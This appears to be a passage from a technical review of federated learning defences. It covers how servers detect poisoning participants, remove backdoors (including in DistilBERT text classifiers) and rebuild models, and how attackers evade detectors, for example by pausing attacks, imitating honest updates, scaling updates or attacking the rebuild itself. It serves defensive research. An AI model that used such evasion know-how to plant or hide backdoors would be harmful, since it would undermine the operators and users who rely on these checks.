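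$$\hat w_{t+1}=\hat w_t-\eta\,\mathcal A(\text{clean updates})-\bar g_t^*$$

After that, the clean participants train alone for another 40 rounds.

Under the formulas that Zhao and colleagues give, the last term repeats the attackers' push, although they say it cancels the attackers' influence. Normal training in the paper also subtracts updates, so subtracting the attackers' average once more moves the model in the same direction again. With one attacker, the formula takes the model to the point that the search chose for its high loss, apart from the clean participants' step. Unless the code uses the opposite sign, FAUN works much like weight negation, as a strong disturbance followed by clean training.

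Whatever the explanation, the recovered models were close to retrained ones:

| Dataset | Accuracy after untargeted attack, FAUN / retrained | Attack success after backdoor, FAUN / retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.3% / 97.8% | 0.5% / 0.3% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 82.2% / 84.5% | 1.3% / 0.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 89.4% / 90.3% | 2.7% / 0.7% |

On the digits, FAUN took 124 seconds, compared with 406 for retraining and 338 to 376 for Crab. It was faster largely because it ran 50 rounds instead of 200. The adversarial rounds seem effective against the attack, since two of them brought its success rate below 10% and eight brought it below 1%.

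### Clean data on the server

A server with clean labelled data could also fine-tune the poisoned model on that data without involving any participants. In the FedRecover experiments on handwritten digits, fine-tuning for 100 passes needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover's accuracy and attack success rate. That is more than the 600 images the average participant held. The examples also had to be representative, because the error rate was much higher when some digits were much more common than others in the 1,000 images.

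Many operators chose federated learning because they could not collect such data. Unlabelled data are easier to obtain, and Wu and colleagues use them to repair the damage that subtraction causes. Their server applies *knowledge distillation*, training the damaged model (the student) to imitate the outputs of the poisoned global model (the teacher).

Using a poisoned teacher sounds dangerous, but if the server's data contain no triggers, the teacher has no occasion to demonstrate the backdoor. The student minimises

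$$T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\sigma(M(x)/T)\,\Vert\,\sigma(M'(x)/T)\right)$$

where $M(x)$ and $M'(x)$ are the raw scores that teacher and student give to the possible labels, $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities, and KL measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The temperature $T$ softens them. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 51%, 31% and 19% at a temperature of 4. The softer version gives the student more information about which labels the teacher considers similar.

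Wu and colleagues also tried distilling the poisoned model into a newly initialised one, which requires no stored history. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Task | Subtraction, then distillation | Distillation into a new model | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.7 / 0.3 | 98.7 / 0.5 | 98.7 / 0.3 |
| Photographs, VGG16 | 84.8 / 2.2 | 78.6 / 1.7 | 84.3 / 3.8 |
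| Photographs, MobileNet | 79.4 / 4.4 | 68.4 / 14.7 | 77.8 / 4.9 |
| Traffic signs | 99.2 / 0.0 | 98.3 / 7.5 | 99.6 / 0.0 |

Subtraction followed by distillation matched retraining throughout and required no work from the participants. Starting from a new model was less accurate on the harder tasks. The traffic-sign result casts doubt on the argument that a backdoor cannot pass from teacher to student. The model misread fewer than 2% of ordinary signs but gave the attacker's label to 7.5% of triggered ones. The retrained model never gave triggered signs that label, so ordinary error is unlikely to explain the result.

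The server's data came from the same distribution as the participants' data and included as many examples as one participant held. An operator who collects public images would probably get worse results. Triggers that appear in the server's images by accident are a smaller concern. In tests on the digits, the student stayed clean as long as fewer than 10% of the server's images contained the trigger. Wu and colleagues count only 21 examples of a natural trigger, such as a car with stripes, among 6,000 pictures.

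### Reconstructing the trigger

If the server knew the trigger, it could train the model to ignore it. In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) try to approximate the trigger with the participants' help during normal training. In each round, every participant searches its own data for suspicious examples and trains a small network, called a generator, to produce imitations of them. The participant sends the generator to the server along with its ordinary update, and the server averages the generators.

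Two tests select the suspicious examples. The first flags images whose internal representations in the network lie far out along the direction in which their class varies most. The second splits each class into two groups by these representations and flags the smaller one.

After training, the server generates 1,000 artificial examples and trains the global model to give every label the same probability on them. It simultaneously trains the model on 500 clean labelled images to preserve ordinary accuracy. The server does not need a list of attackers, so a detector failure would not affect the repair. However, participants must build the example generators during training, so the method cannot repair a model whose operator did not prepare for it.

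Wehbi and colleagues simulated 100 participants with heterogeneous data, 20% to 40% of them malicious. They tested single triggers, several triggers with different target labels, and triggers that work only in combination. On average, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 98.4% to 4.0% on photographs and from 99.1% to 3.9% on traffic signs. It also reduced accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on photographs and 5.0 on traffic signs. They did not compare the repaired model with a retrained one. On photographs, the repaired model misclassified 22% of ordinary images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would receive about 2.5% of images, so ordinary error could account for much of the remaining 4% attack success rate.

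It is less clear that the generated examples resemble the triggers. The grouping test always flags some images, because it splits every class in two whether or not anyone poisoned it. Honest participants therefore train their generators on unusual but clean images, and these participants contribute most of the average. Wehbi and colleagues switched off each of the two tests in turn, but they do not report results for the 500 clean images alone. Those images also came from the test set, so the accuracy figures are slightly less independent.

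The method assumes that attackers poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, which includes searching their own files for suspicious examples. An attacker who controls the device's software could send a useless generator instead.

### Language models

Wu and colleagues also applied distillation to their DistilBERT review classifiers. Each participant had 2,000 reviews, and the attacker's trigger was a harmless sentence at the start of a review. Subtraction followed by distillation reduced the attack success rate to 7.5% on film reviews and 0.4% on business reviews. These rates were close to those after retraining, and accuracy was within half a percentage point of the retrained models. Zhao and colleagues also tested text, but with FastText, a much simpler classifier.

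These experiments provide little evidence about models that write text. A classifier has a short list of possible answers, so a researcher can count how often the attacker's label appears. In a text generator, a trigger could produce insecure code, a false claim or a change of tone, and a test for one of these would miss the others. Subtraction also needs more storage for larger models. For a model with a billion parameters, the running total takes up 4 GB per participant if everyone trains all the weights.

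### Removed or only suppressed?

A low attack success rate shows that the repaired model no longer responds to the trigger the researchers tested. The backdoor may be gone, or the model may still contain most of it and respond to a slightly different input.

In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, four attackers each planted a different small pattern in images of the digit 6, and the final attack used all four patterns together. The server subtracted one attacker's updates and repaired the model by distillation. That attacker's pattern stopped working, but the combined pattern still worked, so testing only the first of these would have made the repair look complete. The server had to remove at least two of the four attackers to disable the combined pattern.

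The usual measure also doesn't check whether the repaired model's answer is correct. It counts only how often the model gives the attacker's label, so a road-sign model that reads a triggered stop sign as a speed limit scores perfectly if the attacker wanted a priority sign. This matters most for SCRUB-FL, which trains the model to be undecided about suspicious inputs. A model trained without the attacker would usually recognise the stop sign despite the trigger. Measuring accuracy on triggered inputs against their true labels would show how far the repaired model falls short of that.

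Comparing the internal representations of the repaired model with those of a retrained one provides better evidence. Khalil and colleagues measured how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. After recovery, the model with the reversed layer closely resembled the retrained model and differed from the one that had only continued training. This suggests that the repair really reorganised the network, although similarity measured across all inputs could hide a difference that appears only with a trigger.

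Another check would be to poison the repaired and retrained models again with a few triggered examples. If the backdoor returned much faster in the repaired model, some of it must have remained. This check would be especially relevant to FedUP, because the weights it sets to zero stay trainable, and an attacker the detector missed could poison them again during the recovery rounds.

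## How does a server decide which participants are clean?

Apart from SCRUB-FL, every recovery method described so far needs a list of participants to exclude. Researchers who simulate an attack already have that list, but an operator has to compile it from indirect evidence. The meaning of "verified clean" therefore depends on the evidence used.

| Evidence | What the operator learns | What can slip through |
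|---|---|---|
| No anomaly found | The updates looked ordinary to one detector during the rounds it covered | Attacks that imitate ordinary updates or pause during those rounds |
| Agreement with trusted data | The updates pointed roughly the same way as training on data the operator collected | Backdoors that leave ordinary behaviour alone |
| Secured device or known identity | Which program the device ran, or who is responsible for it | False data fed into the correct program |
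| Audit of the data | The inspected records and labels looked right | Records outside the sample, and later changes |

A secured device can produce a signed record of the program it ran. This prevents an attacker from writing updates by hand, but the correct program still computes a harmful update from mislabelled data. Identity checks make it harder to register thousands of fake participants, but they don't reveal that an intruder has taken over a real hospital's server.

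An audit is more likely to detect an attack when more of the data is poisoned. Suppose an auditor inspects 50 random records and recognises every poisoned one. If the attacker poisoned a tenth of the data, as in the backdoor experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the chance of missing the attack is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If the attacker poisoned 1%, the chance is about 61%. Audits also require someone to look at records that federated learning was supposed to keep private. A few hospitals might accept this, but millions of phone users probably would not.

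Most published detectors use only the participants' updates, sometimes together with a small trusted dataset. A participant who passes has behaved acceptably by one measure but may still be dishonest. Under secure aggregation, the server can't run these checks on individual participants because it can't see their separate updates.

### Consistency from one round to the next

An honest participant's updates change in a predictable way as the global model moves. *FLDetector* uses this to predict each participant's gradient from the previous one:

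$$\hat g_t^i=g_{t-1}^i+\hat H_t(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

The server estimates one Hessian, $\hat H_t$, for all participants from past global models and combined updates, and uses it to predict each participant's gradient. A participant's mismatch is the distance between its predicted and actual gradients. The server divides each mismatch by the total for all participants, then averages the result over recent rounds to get the participant's score. If the scores form more than one group, the server splits them into two and flags the group with the higher average.

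In the one-parameter example, $w$ rose by 5 between rounds 1 and 2 and the average update fell from 5 to 3.33, so the server estimates that updates fall by a third of any rise in $w$. By round 3, $w$ has risen by another 3.33, so the server expects every update to fall by 1.11.

| | Update in round 2 | Predicted for round 3 | Actual | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −2.61 | −3.17 | 0.56 |
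| B | −0.5 | −1.61 | −2.17 | 0.56 |
| Attacker | +12 | +10.89 | +12 | 1.11 |

The attacker's mismatch is twice as large as anyone else's. A and B also have some mismatch because the attacker's updates never respond to $w$, which distorts the estimated curvature. Two such attackers and one honest participant would distort the estimate so much that the honest participant would have twice the mismatch of each attacker, and the server would flag the honest participant instead.

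An attacker can avoid the mismatch by running the normal software on false data. If its data fit best at 26, its first update would be +13, which is more harmful than +12, but its later updates would change with $w$ exactly as A's and B's do. All three mismatches would then be zero. Pausing the attack also works, since in the FLDetector experiments the attackers' scores fell to the levels of honest participants when they stopped attacking. A server that relies on the latest scores could clear an attacker whose backdoor is already in the model.

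### Agreement with a small trusted dataset

The server can also compare participants with data it trusts. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect about 100 clean examples and train on them in every round, as if it were a participant. (Xiaoyu Cao was also the first author of FedRecover.) They cite Google, which had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset. If $g_0$ is the server's update, participant $i$ receives the trust score

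$$TS_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

This is the cosine similarity between the two updates, with negative values clipped to zero. The server rescales every participant's update to the length of its own, then averages them, weighted by trust score. Suppose the server's update is (3, 4):

| Participant | Update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
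|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, honest | (8, 6) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| Unusual, honest | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | no weight |
| Crude attacker | (−30, −40) | −1 | 0 | no weight |
| Careful attacker | (0, 50) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |

The combined update is (2.18, 3.91). Rescaling removed the careful attacker's size advantage, but the attacker still has almost as much influence as the typical honest participant, while the unusual honest participant has none.

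Cao, Fang and colleagues tested FLTrust with 20% attackers on images and smartphone motion data. On photographs (CIFAR-10), their strongest attack, designed specifically for FLTrust, raised FLTrust's error rate from 18% to 20% and the median's from 25% to 82%. Against FLTrust, backdoors succeeded at most 3% of the time on all six datasets. Without the clipping, FLTrust's error rate on handwritten digits was 28% even when nobody attacked, compared with 5% for the full method.

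These results depend on the trusted data being representative. On the digits, the researchers drew a growing share of the 100 trusted examples from a single digit. The error rate stayed at 8% or below under every attack when that share was 40%, but at 80% it reached 90% under the strongest attack, no better than guessing. On photographs, drawing 80% from one class ruined the model even with no attacker present. A biased trusted set makes honest participants with other data appear to push the model in the wrong direction.

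The paper also proves a bound on the final error for any number of attackers, but the proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that every participant's data come from the same distribution as the trusted data. The error term includes a factor of roughly $\sqrt{2d\log 6/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ is the number of trusted examples. For a million parameters and 100 trusted examples, the factor is about 190, which is far too large for a useful guarantee.

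FLTrust assigns weights to participants in each round but doesn't produce a list of attackers. An operator who needs a list for a rebuild would have to accumulate the weights across rounds and choose a cut-off, and the experiments did not test this.

### Grouping by similarity

Without trusted data, the server can compare participants with each other. Krum, a method from 2017, gives each update a score based on its nearest neighbours:

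$$s_i=\sum_{j\in\Gamma_i}\lVert g_j-g_i\rVert^2$$

The set $\Gamma_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $g_i$, where $n$ is the number of participants and $f$ is the assumed maximum number of attackers. Krum applies only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum, a variant, averages several low-scoring updates.

Suppose seven participants report 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0 for one parameter. The two who report 2.0 are attackers, and the participant at 3.0 is honest but has unusual data. With $f=2$, each score uses three neighbours. The participant at 1.2 scores lowest, at 0.09. Each attacker scores 1.0, and the unusual participant scores 4.56. If the server excluded the two participants with the highest scores, it would remove the honest participant and only one of the attackers.

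Ignoring unusual participants can make a model less accurate even without an attack. In the FLTrust experiments on photographs, Krum's error rate was 54%, compared with 16% for plain averaging.

Romandini and colleagues list many later variations. Auror groups updates with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, while FedDMC compresses them first, then groups them with a binary tree. LFighter examines only the output layer, where flipped labels have the clearest effect. FoolsGold reverses the usual assumption and treats unusually similar participants as suspicious, because attackers with a common goal may send almost the same update. This would catch the two attackers at 2.0, but it could also penalise honest participants whose data are similar.

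SlideFU, the window-based recovery method by Cai and colleagues, combines similarity with consistency. It compresses the last layer's values and gives each participant the trust factor

$$\rho_i=\gamma\cos(g_t^i,\theta_t)+(1-\gamma)\cos(g_t^i,g_{t-1}^i)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the global model and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two parts. The server removes a fixed percentage of participants with the lowest factors.

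Comparing an update with the global model is questionable, although Cai and colleagues argue that the model reflects the centre of most updates. The model's parameters are their starting values plus all the changes made in training, so a useful update late in training may point in quite a different direction. The server also runs the detector only after a marked drop in accuracy, so a backdoor that leaves accuracy intact would never trigger it.

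### Active test queries

In *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the server runs a four-step test on participants instead of only observing them.

1. The server takes the participant's previous update, scales it to length 1 and adds a little noise to a tenth of its values. The default limit keeps the cosine similarity with the original at 0.95.
2. It sends this to the participant as if it were the new combined update.
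3. The participant applies it, trains and replies with a new update.
4. The server compares the reply with the test update.

If $S$ is the cosine similarity between the test update and the reply $g$, the *abnormality* is

$$\alpha=\begin{cases}-S\,\lVert g\rVert & \text{if } S<0\\[2pt] -S/\lVert g\rVert & \text{if } S\ge 0\end{cases}$$

A reply of length 2 that points partly in the opposite direction, with $S=-0.5$, has an abnormality of 1. A reply with $S=0.8$ has an abnormality of −0.4. Each participant starts with a trust score of 1 and loses a tenth of any positive abnormality, so ten replies like the first would exclude a participant. Trust rises only after about ten good rounds in a row, which stops attackers from regaining it quickly. A server that needs a list of clean participants can instead split the abnormalities into two groups and treat the smaller group as malicious.

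The test relies on malicious updates varying more than honest ones. Honest participants keep moving the model towards their own data, so their updates stay fairly stable. The attacks that Yan and colleagues study calculate each malicious update from the honest ones, and a small change in the honest updates can change the malicious update a lot. Their proof that malicious updates vary more contains an error, because it treats the variance of the largest of several values as equal to the largest of their variances. For example, if two numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each has a variance of 1/12, but the larger of the two has a variance of 1/18.

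The attacker in the one-parameter example would pass RECESS's tests. It replies +12 to every test, so its direction never changes, $S$ is 1 and its trust never falls. FLDetector catches this attacker because of the same constant replies that keep its trust high in RECESS. Yan and colleagues exclude a similar attack, MPAF, in which fake participants pull the model towards a fixed bad target. They consider it unrealistic and suggest adding a median or Krum to defend against it.

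Their tests included FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from 3,400 people whose data differ naturally. The server selected 60 participants per round, 20% of participants were malicious, and the attackers knew the honest updates. DnC is a detector that searches for the main direction in which updates differ. The figures below are the model's accuracy.

| Attack | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | DnC | RECESS |
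|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 82.4% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Little Is Enough | 81.5% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 79.6% |
| Optimised against the server's rule | 61.3% | 76.2% | 36.6% | 81.5% |
| Kept close to the honest updates (Min-Sum) | 59.8% | 71.5% | 6.9% | 79.7% |

RECESS handled the optimised attacks best, and it lost almost no accuracy when nobody attacked. Little Is Enough, which makes small and steady changes, did more damage to RECESS than to the other defences. Yan and colleagues judge all defences by the accuracy of the trained model, as most of this literature does. An operator who compiles an exclusion list also needs to know how many honest participants the detector flags and how many attackers it misses, because the model can be accurate even when both numbers are high.

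### When attackers are the majority

Suppose ten participants train a one-parameter model. Four have data best fit by a parameter value of 3, and the other six have data best fit by 9. If the six are honest, the right answer is 9. But six attackers could invent data best fit by 9 and train on that data with the normal software, and the server would receive the same updates. Any rule that uses only the updates must make the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

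Detectors favour the larger group of participants, on the assumption that most participants are honest. Romandini and colleagues note that existing detectors become ineffective once attackers outnumber honest participants.

If the server selects only some participants per round, the assumption that most participants are honest has to hold for each selection. With 30 attackers among 100 participants and ten selected at random each round, attackers form a majority in about 39 of every 1,000 rounds. In those rounds, a detector that compares only the current updates might flag the honest participants. Averaging scores over many rounds reduces this risk.

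Letting the participants decide does not remove the assumption. *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) replaces the central server with a blockchain, a shared record that all participants maintain. Each participant trains on a public dataset, uses 45 numbers to summarise how the gradients behave, and trains an *isolation forest* on many such summaries. The forest detects unusual cases because a few random splits are enough to separate them from the rest. The participants vote on which forest to use, then vote on every update it has assessed. An update needs more than half of the votes to be accepted.

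Carney and colleagues assume that attackers are not a majority. Even then, their way of choosing the judge looks weak, because participants score each candidate forest only on whether it accepts clean data. An attacker could submit a forest that accepts all data and get a perfect score.

### What a small verified core changes

The server can use outside information to tell which of the two groups is honest. In the example with ten participants, a few trustworthy records best fit by a value near 3 would show that the group of four is honest, even though it is smaller.

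*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies the case where only a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is good, possibly far less than half, and an adversary chose the rest. When the good data is a minority, no method can always return one correct answer. For a broad class of convex problems, the paper shows how to produce a short list of candidate models, at least one of which is approximately correct. The list can be short because the data has room for only a few groups as large as the good one. If 30% of participants are honest, at most three non-overlapping groups can be that large.

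The server then uses a small set of verified examples to choose among the candidates on the list. The set only has to be large enough to tell the candidates apart, which usually takes much less data than training a model. The operator therefore needs a sufficiently large honest minority and a little data that is certainly clean, rather than an honest majority.

FLTrust applies a similar idea but doesn't produce a list of models. On the digits, a model trained on only the 100 trusted examples had an error rate of 21%, while using the same examples to weight the participants reduced it to 5%. Cao, Fang and colleagues report good results in one test on the digits when up to 90% of participants were attackers. But when they tested the strongest attack on all six datasets, they claim error rates close to those of an unattacked model only when up to about 40% to 60% of participants were attackers,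 depending on the dataset.

The server can use the verified data to choose between candidates only if the candidates behave differently on that data. A hidden backdoor does not change how a candidate behaves on data without triggers, so the server might select a candidate that contains a backdoor.

### Honest but unusual participants

Even when most participants are honest, heterogeneous data can prevent a server from identifying the attackers. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the value that best fits the data is 0 for eight participants and 5 for two others. If all ten are honest, the best shared value is 1, but if the two are attackers, it is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so its safest choice is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 either way.

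Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable. For any training method, there are cases in which its final model $\hat w$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla f(\hat w)\rVert^2\ \ge\ c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

Here $f$ is the average loss of the honest participants. Its gradient $\nabla f$ is zero at their best shared model, so the left side measures how far from that model training has stopped. $\mathbb E$ is the average over any randomness in the method. $\delta$ is the share of attackers the server has to allow for. $\zeta^2$ bounds the average squared distance between one honest participant's gradient and the average honest gradient, so it is large when the honest participants' data differ a lot. $c$ is a fixed positive number.

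In the example, $\delta$ is 0.2. If all ten participants are honest, eight are 1 away from the average and two are 4 away, so $\zeta^2=(8\times1+2\times16)/10=4$. The squared error of the safest choice is 0.25, about a third of $\delta\zeta^2=0.8$. If the best fit for the two unusual participants were 10 instead of 5, both $\zeta^2$ and the squared error would quadruple.

More data would not help here, although it does under the bound by Yin and colleagues, which assumes that everyone's data come from the same distribution. More records from a children's hospital would only confirm that its patients differ from everyone else's. The server also cannot measure $\zeta$ reliably, since it doesn't know which gradients are honest. The bound need not limit an operator who knows that the participant is a children's hospital, because that information does not come from the updates.

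In *bucketing*, the remedy proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, the server shuffles the participants, averages their updates in small groups and applies a robust rule to the averages. Group averages differ less than individual updates, which helps the rule work. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out two weaknesses. An unlucky shuffle may not reduce the differences at all, and if every attacker lands in a different group, the share of contaminated inputs grows by a factor equal to the group size. With 20% attackers and groups of three, that share could reach 60%. Bucketing also makes it harder to decide whom to exclude, because a suspicious average does not identify the participant responsible.

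*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) found that existing detectors often mistake honest participants for attackers, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together. The paper's method, SafeFL, uses the sequence of global models to generate artificial data, then tests how each participant's model behaves on that data. The server doesn't need to collect a trusted dataset, but those global models may already be poisoned.

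A server that investigates after an attack can have better evidence than one that monitors training, because someone may have reported a specific wrong answer. FLForensics, the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, takes a misclassified input and measures how strongly each participant's past updates pushed the model towards the wrong label. In tests with heterogeneous data, it identified all or nearly all participants correctly, and on photographs it flagged no honest participants.

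In those tests, a simpler version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest participants, or at least eight in each test. An honest participant with many examples of a class also pushes the model towards that label, so the full method also measures each participant's effect on a genuine example of the class. Honest updates should help with that example much more than an attacker's would.

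These are the most encouraging detection results here, but they depend on having both stored updates from the rounds in which the attack happened and an input that it affected. An operator who suspects a backdoor but hasn't seen it triggered has no such input to start from.

### Strict and permissive admission

Once the operator has the evidence, it needs a rule for doubtful cases. A *permissive* rule removes only participants with evidence against them, while a *strict* rule admits only those with evidence in their favour. A participant with little history is therefore kept under the permissive rule and excluded under the strict one.

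RECESS is permissive because every participant starts with full trust and loses it through bad replies. FLTrust is stricter because a participant has no influence in a round unless its update agrees with the trusted data. A consortium that admits only hospitals with audited records would be stricter still.

SlideFU removes a fixed percentage of participants, regardless of how many look suspicious. With 50 participants and a limit of 20%, it removes ten. At least ten attackers therefore remain if there were 20 to begin with, while at least five honest participants are removed if there were only five attackers. The setting only works if the operator already has a good estimate of the number of attackers.

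The size of the system also affects how far the operator should trust a permissive rule. Suppose a detector catches every attacker and wrongly flags 1% of honest participants. In a consortium of 100 participants with 20 attackers, it flags the 20 attackers and about one honest participant. Now consider a system of 100,000 phones where 0.1% are attackers, the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for data poisoning. The same detector flags 100 attackers and 999 honest users, so about nine in ten of the excluded users are honest.

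A strict rule that accepts only verified participants avoids depending on the detector but can leave little data to train on. If 80 of 100 participants are honest and the operator can verify only 15, the rebuild loses the data of the other 65. Those 15 may also be unrepresentative, because large organisations with good records and technical staff are easier to verify than small ones. How strict the rule should be depends partly on how much harm is caused during recovery by excluding honest participants and by admitting malicious ones.

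An operator could start with only the audited hospitals, then admit others whose updates agree with theirs. The audited hospitals' updates would replace the comparison update that FLTrust computes from a trusted dataset. This would recover much of the data lost by starting with a small group. However, the server would judge the later participants only by their updates, so a backdoor that agrees with ordinary training could return with them.

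## What happens when the trusted subset is wrong?

A detector can miss attackers, who then help build the new model, or wrongly flag honest participants, whose data is then left out. For example, it might miss 10% of attackers and wrongly flag 5% of honest participants.

| | 20 attackers among 100 | 20 attackers among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers removed | 18 | 18 |
| Honest participants removed | 4 | 49 |
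| Honest share of those removed | 18% | 73% |
| Attackers left in the trusted subset | 2 of 78 | 2 of 933 |

In the larger system, most of the removed participants are honest, as in the earlier example of 100,000 phones. The two missed attackers also have less influence, since each is one of 933 participants.

The calculation treats detection errors as random, but real detectors are most likely to miss attackers who imitate honest updates and to flag honest participants with unusual data. The two remaining attackers are therefore probably the most skilful, and the honest participants who were removed may be the hardest to replace.

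### Missed attackers resume the attack

An attacker that the detector misses can attack again whenever the server requests fresh updates. Retraining from scratch requires these updates in every round, while FedRecover requires them in about one round in nine. Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover after an untargeted attack, with up to half of the attackers missed and still attacking. Its error rate almost matched that of retraining from scratch with the same attackers missed, except when the server combined updates by plain averaging. In that case, FedRecover did worse once the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers (eight of the usual 20).

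Matching retraining is a weaker result here than with a perfect list, because the missed attackers also take part in the retraining. Cao and colleagues attribute FedRecover's resilience to the small number of rounds with fresh updates, but in all the other rounds the server estimates the missed attackers' updates using their stored, malicious ones. In the one-parameter example, the attacker sends +12 whatever the model's value, so the server would estimate +12 even in rounds when it doesn't request an update. The median and the trimmed mean can limit the effect of a few such updates, which probably explains why only plain averaging had trouble.

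Attackers who escape detection can also offset the removal of the others by scaling up their updates. Suppose 80 honest participants, half with A's data and half with B's, train with 20 attackers who each send an update of +12. Under plain averaging, the parameter settles at 9, compared with 3 without the attackers. If the detector leaves two attackers and 76 honest participants, it settles at 3.6. But if those two attackers send +120 each, it settles at 9.3, so removing the other 18 has not reduced the error.

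Cao and colleagues tested this kind of scaling with a backdoor on handwritten digits. The attack success rate stayed low and the error rate rose slightly. However, the server used the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values however large they are. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar backdoor on the same dataset with all 20 attackers active. It succeeded 99% of the time under plain averaging but only 1% under the trimmed mean. The low success rate after scaling may therefore be due more to the aggregation rule than to FedRecover, so it isn't evidence that FedRecover is safe with plain averaging.

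### Attackers who wait for the rebuild

Wang and colleagues also designed BadUnlearn, an attack on the recovery itself. Some malicious participants behave honestly throughout training, so their past behaviour gives a detector no basis for flagging them. When the rebuild starts, they send updates that pull the new model towards the poisoned one.

In the experiments, the server removed the 20 known attackers from a group of 100, and 16 of the remaining 80 then attacked the rebuild. The attacker therefore controlled 36 of the original 100 participants. The table gives error rates on handwritten digits after an untargeted attack during training. UnlearnGuard-Dist and UnlearnGuard-Dir are two versions of the defence that the same paper proposes.

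| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover, rebuild not attacked | FedRecover, BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard-Dist, BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard-Dir, BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 23% | 5% | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Median | 41% | 11% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 15% | 23% | 14% | 6% |

Under BadUnlearn, FedRecover produced a model about as bad as the poisoned model it was meant to replace, even with robust aggregation rules. Attackers who did not know the server's aggregation rule did almost as much damage. After a backdoor attack on a system with plain averaging, the rebuilt model misclassified only 4% of ordinary digits but gave the attacker's label to 98% of triggered ones. An operator who checked only accuracy on ordinary digits would have thought the recovery had worked.

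Wang and colleagues report results for retraining from scratch only for rebuilds that nobody attacked. The hidden attackers would take part in every round of retraining, so it might have done no better than FedRecover.

### Checking estimates against a participant's past

UnlearnGuard estimates updates as FedRecover does but checks each estimate against the same participant's stored updates. If $\hat g_t^i$ is the estimate for participant $i$ in round $t$ and $\bar g_s^i$ the stored update from round $s$, UnlearnGuard-Dist accepts the estimate if

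$$\max_{s}\lVert\hat g_t^i-\bar g_s^i\rVert\ \le\ \max_{s,s'}\lVert\bar g_s^i-\bar g_{s'}^i\rVert$$

where $s$ and $s'$ run over round $t$ and the five rounds before it. The estimate may be no further from any recent update than those updates are from each other. If it fails, the server asks the participant for a fresh update.

Estimating updates from stored ones works against attackers who behaved honestly during training, because their stored updates are honest and so are the estimates based on them. These attackers can act only in the first five rounds, when every client sends fresh updates, and whenever an estimate fails the check. If an attacker sent malicious updates during training and escaped detection, its stored updates are malicious too, so a malicious estimate would match them and pass the check.

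The check can also reject good estimates after a strong attack. In rounds 5 to 10 of the one-parameter example, A's stored updates run from −5.0 to −6.3, because the attacker had pushed the model far too high. At the correct value of 3, A would send −0.5. UnlearnGuard-Dist would reject an estimate of −0.5, although it is exactly right, and ask A to compute the update again. If this happened often, participants would have to do much of the computation that FedRecover is meant to spare them, and hidden attackers would get more chances to attack. Wang and colleagues report error rates but not how many fresh updates the server requested.

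UnlearnGuard-Dir is supposed to check the direction of an estimate as well, and then rescales it to the typical length of recent updates. The published condition requires the estimate's highest cosine similarity with recent updates to be no greater than the highest similarity among those updates. Read literally, this condition passes every estimate, because each stored update has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the limit is always 1. The server would then stop requesting fresh updates after five rounds, which would shut the attackers out but should also make the model inaccurate, as happened when FedRecover ran without periodic correction. The code presumably uses a different condition.

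Wang and colleagues describe UnlearnGuard as provably robust, but their theorem repeats FedRecover's bound, including the assumption that the detector found every attacker. The bound has no term for harmful updates during the rebuild, so it doesn't cover BadUnlearn. The evidence for the defence is therefore experimental and comes from a single dataset of digits. On that dataset, the defence worked reasonably well even against attackers who knew the check, with error rates of 6% to 16% for UnlearnGuard-Dist and 5% to 8% for UnlearnGuard-Dir.

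### Allowing for attackers the detector missed

An operator can also keep a robust aggregation rule during the rebuild and set it to tolerate more attackers than the detector is likely to have missed. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out the worst-case error when this number is set wrong. If the rule tolerates fewer attackers than are present, the error can be arbitrarily large, as with a trimmed mean that discards too few values.

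If $\hat f$ is at least $f$, the error has a limit. Chen and colleagues measure it by the squared distance between the combined update and the honest participants' average. In the worst case, this is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

times the honest updates' own variance, and some rules come within a constant factor of that. With two attackers among the 78 remaining participants, the fraction is 0.03 for a rule that tolerates two, 0.15 for one that tolerates ten and 0.65 for one that tolerates 30.

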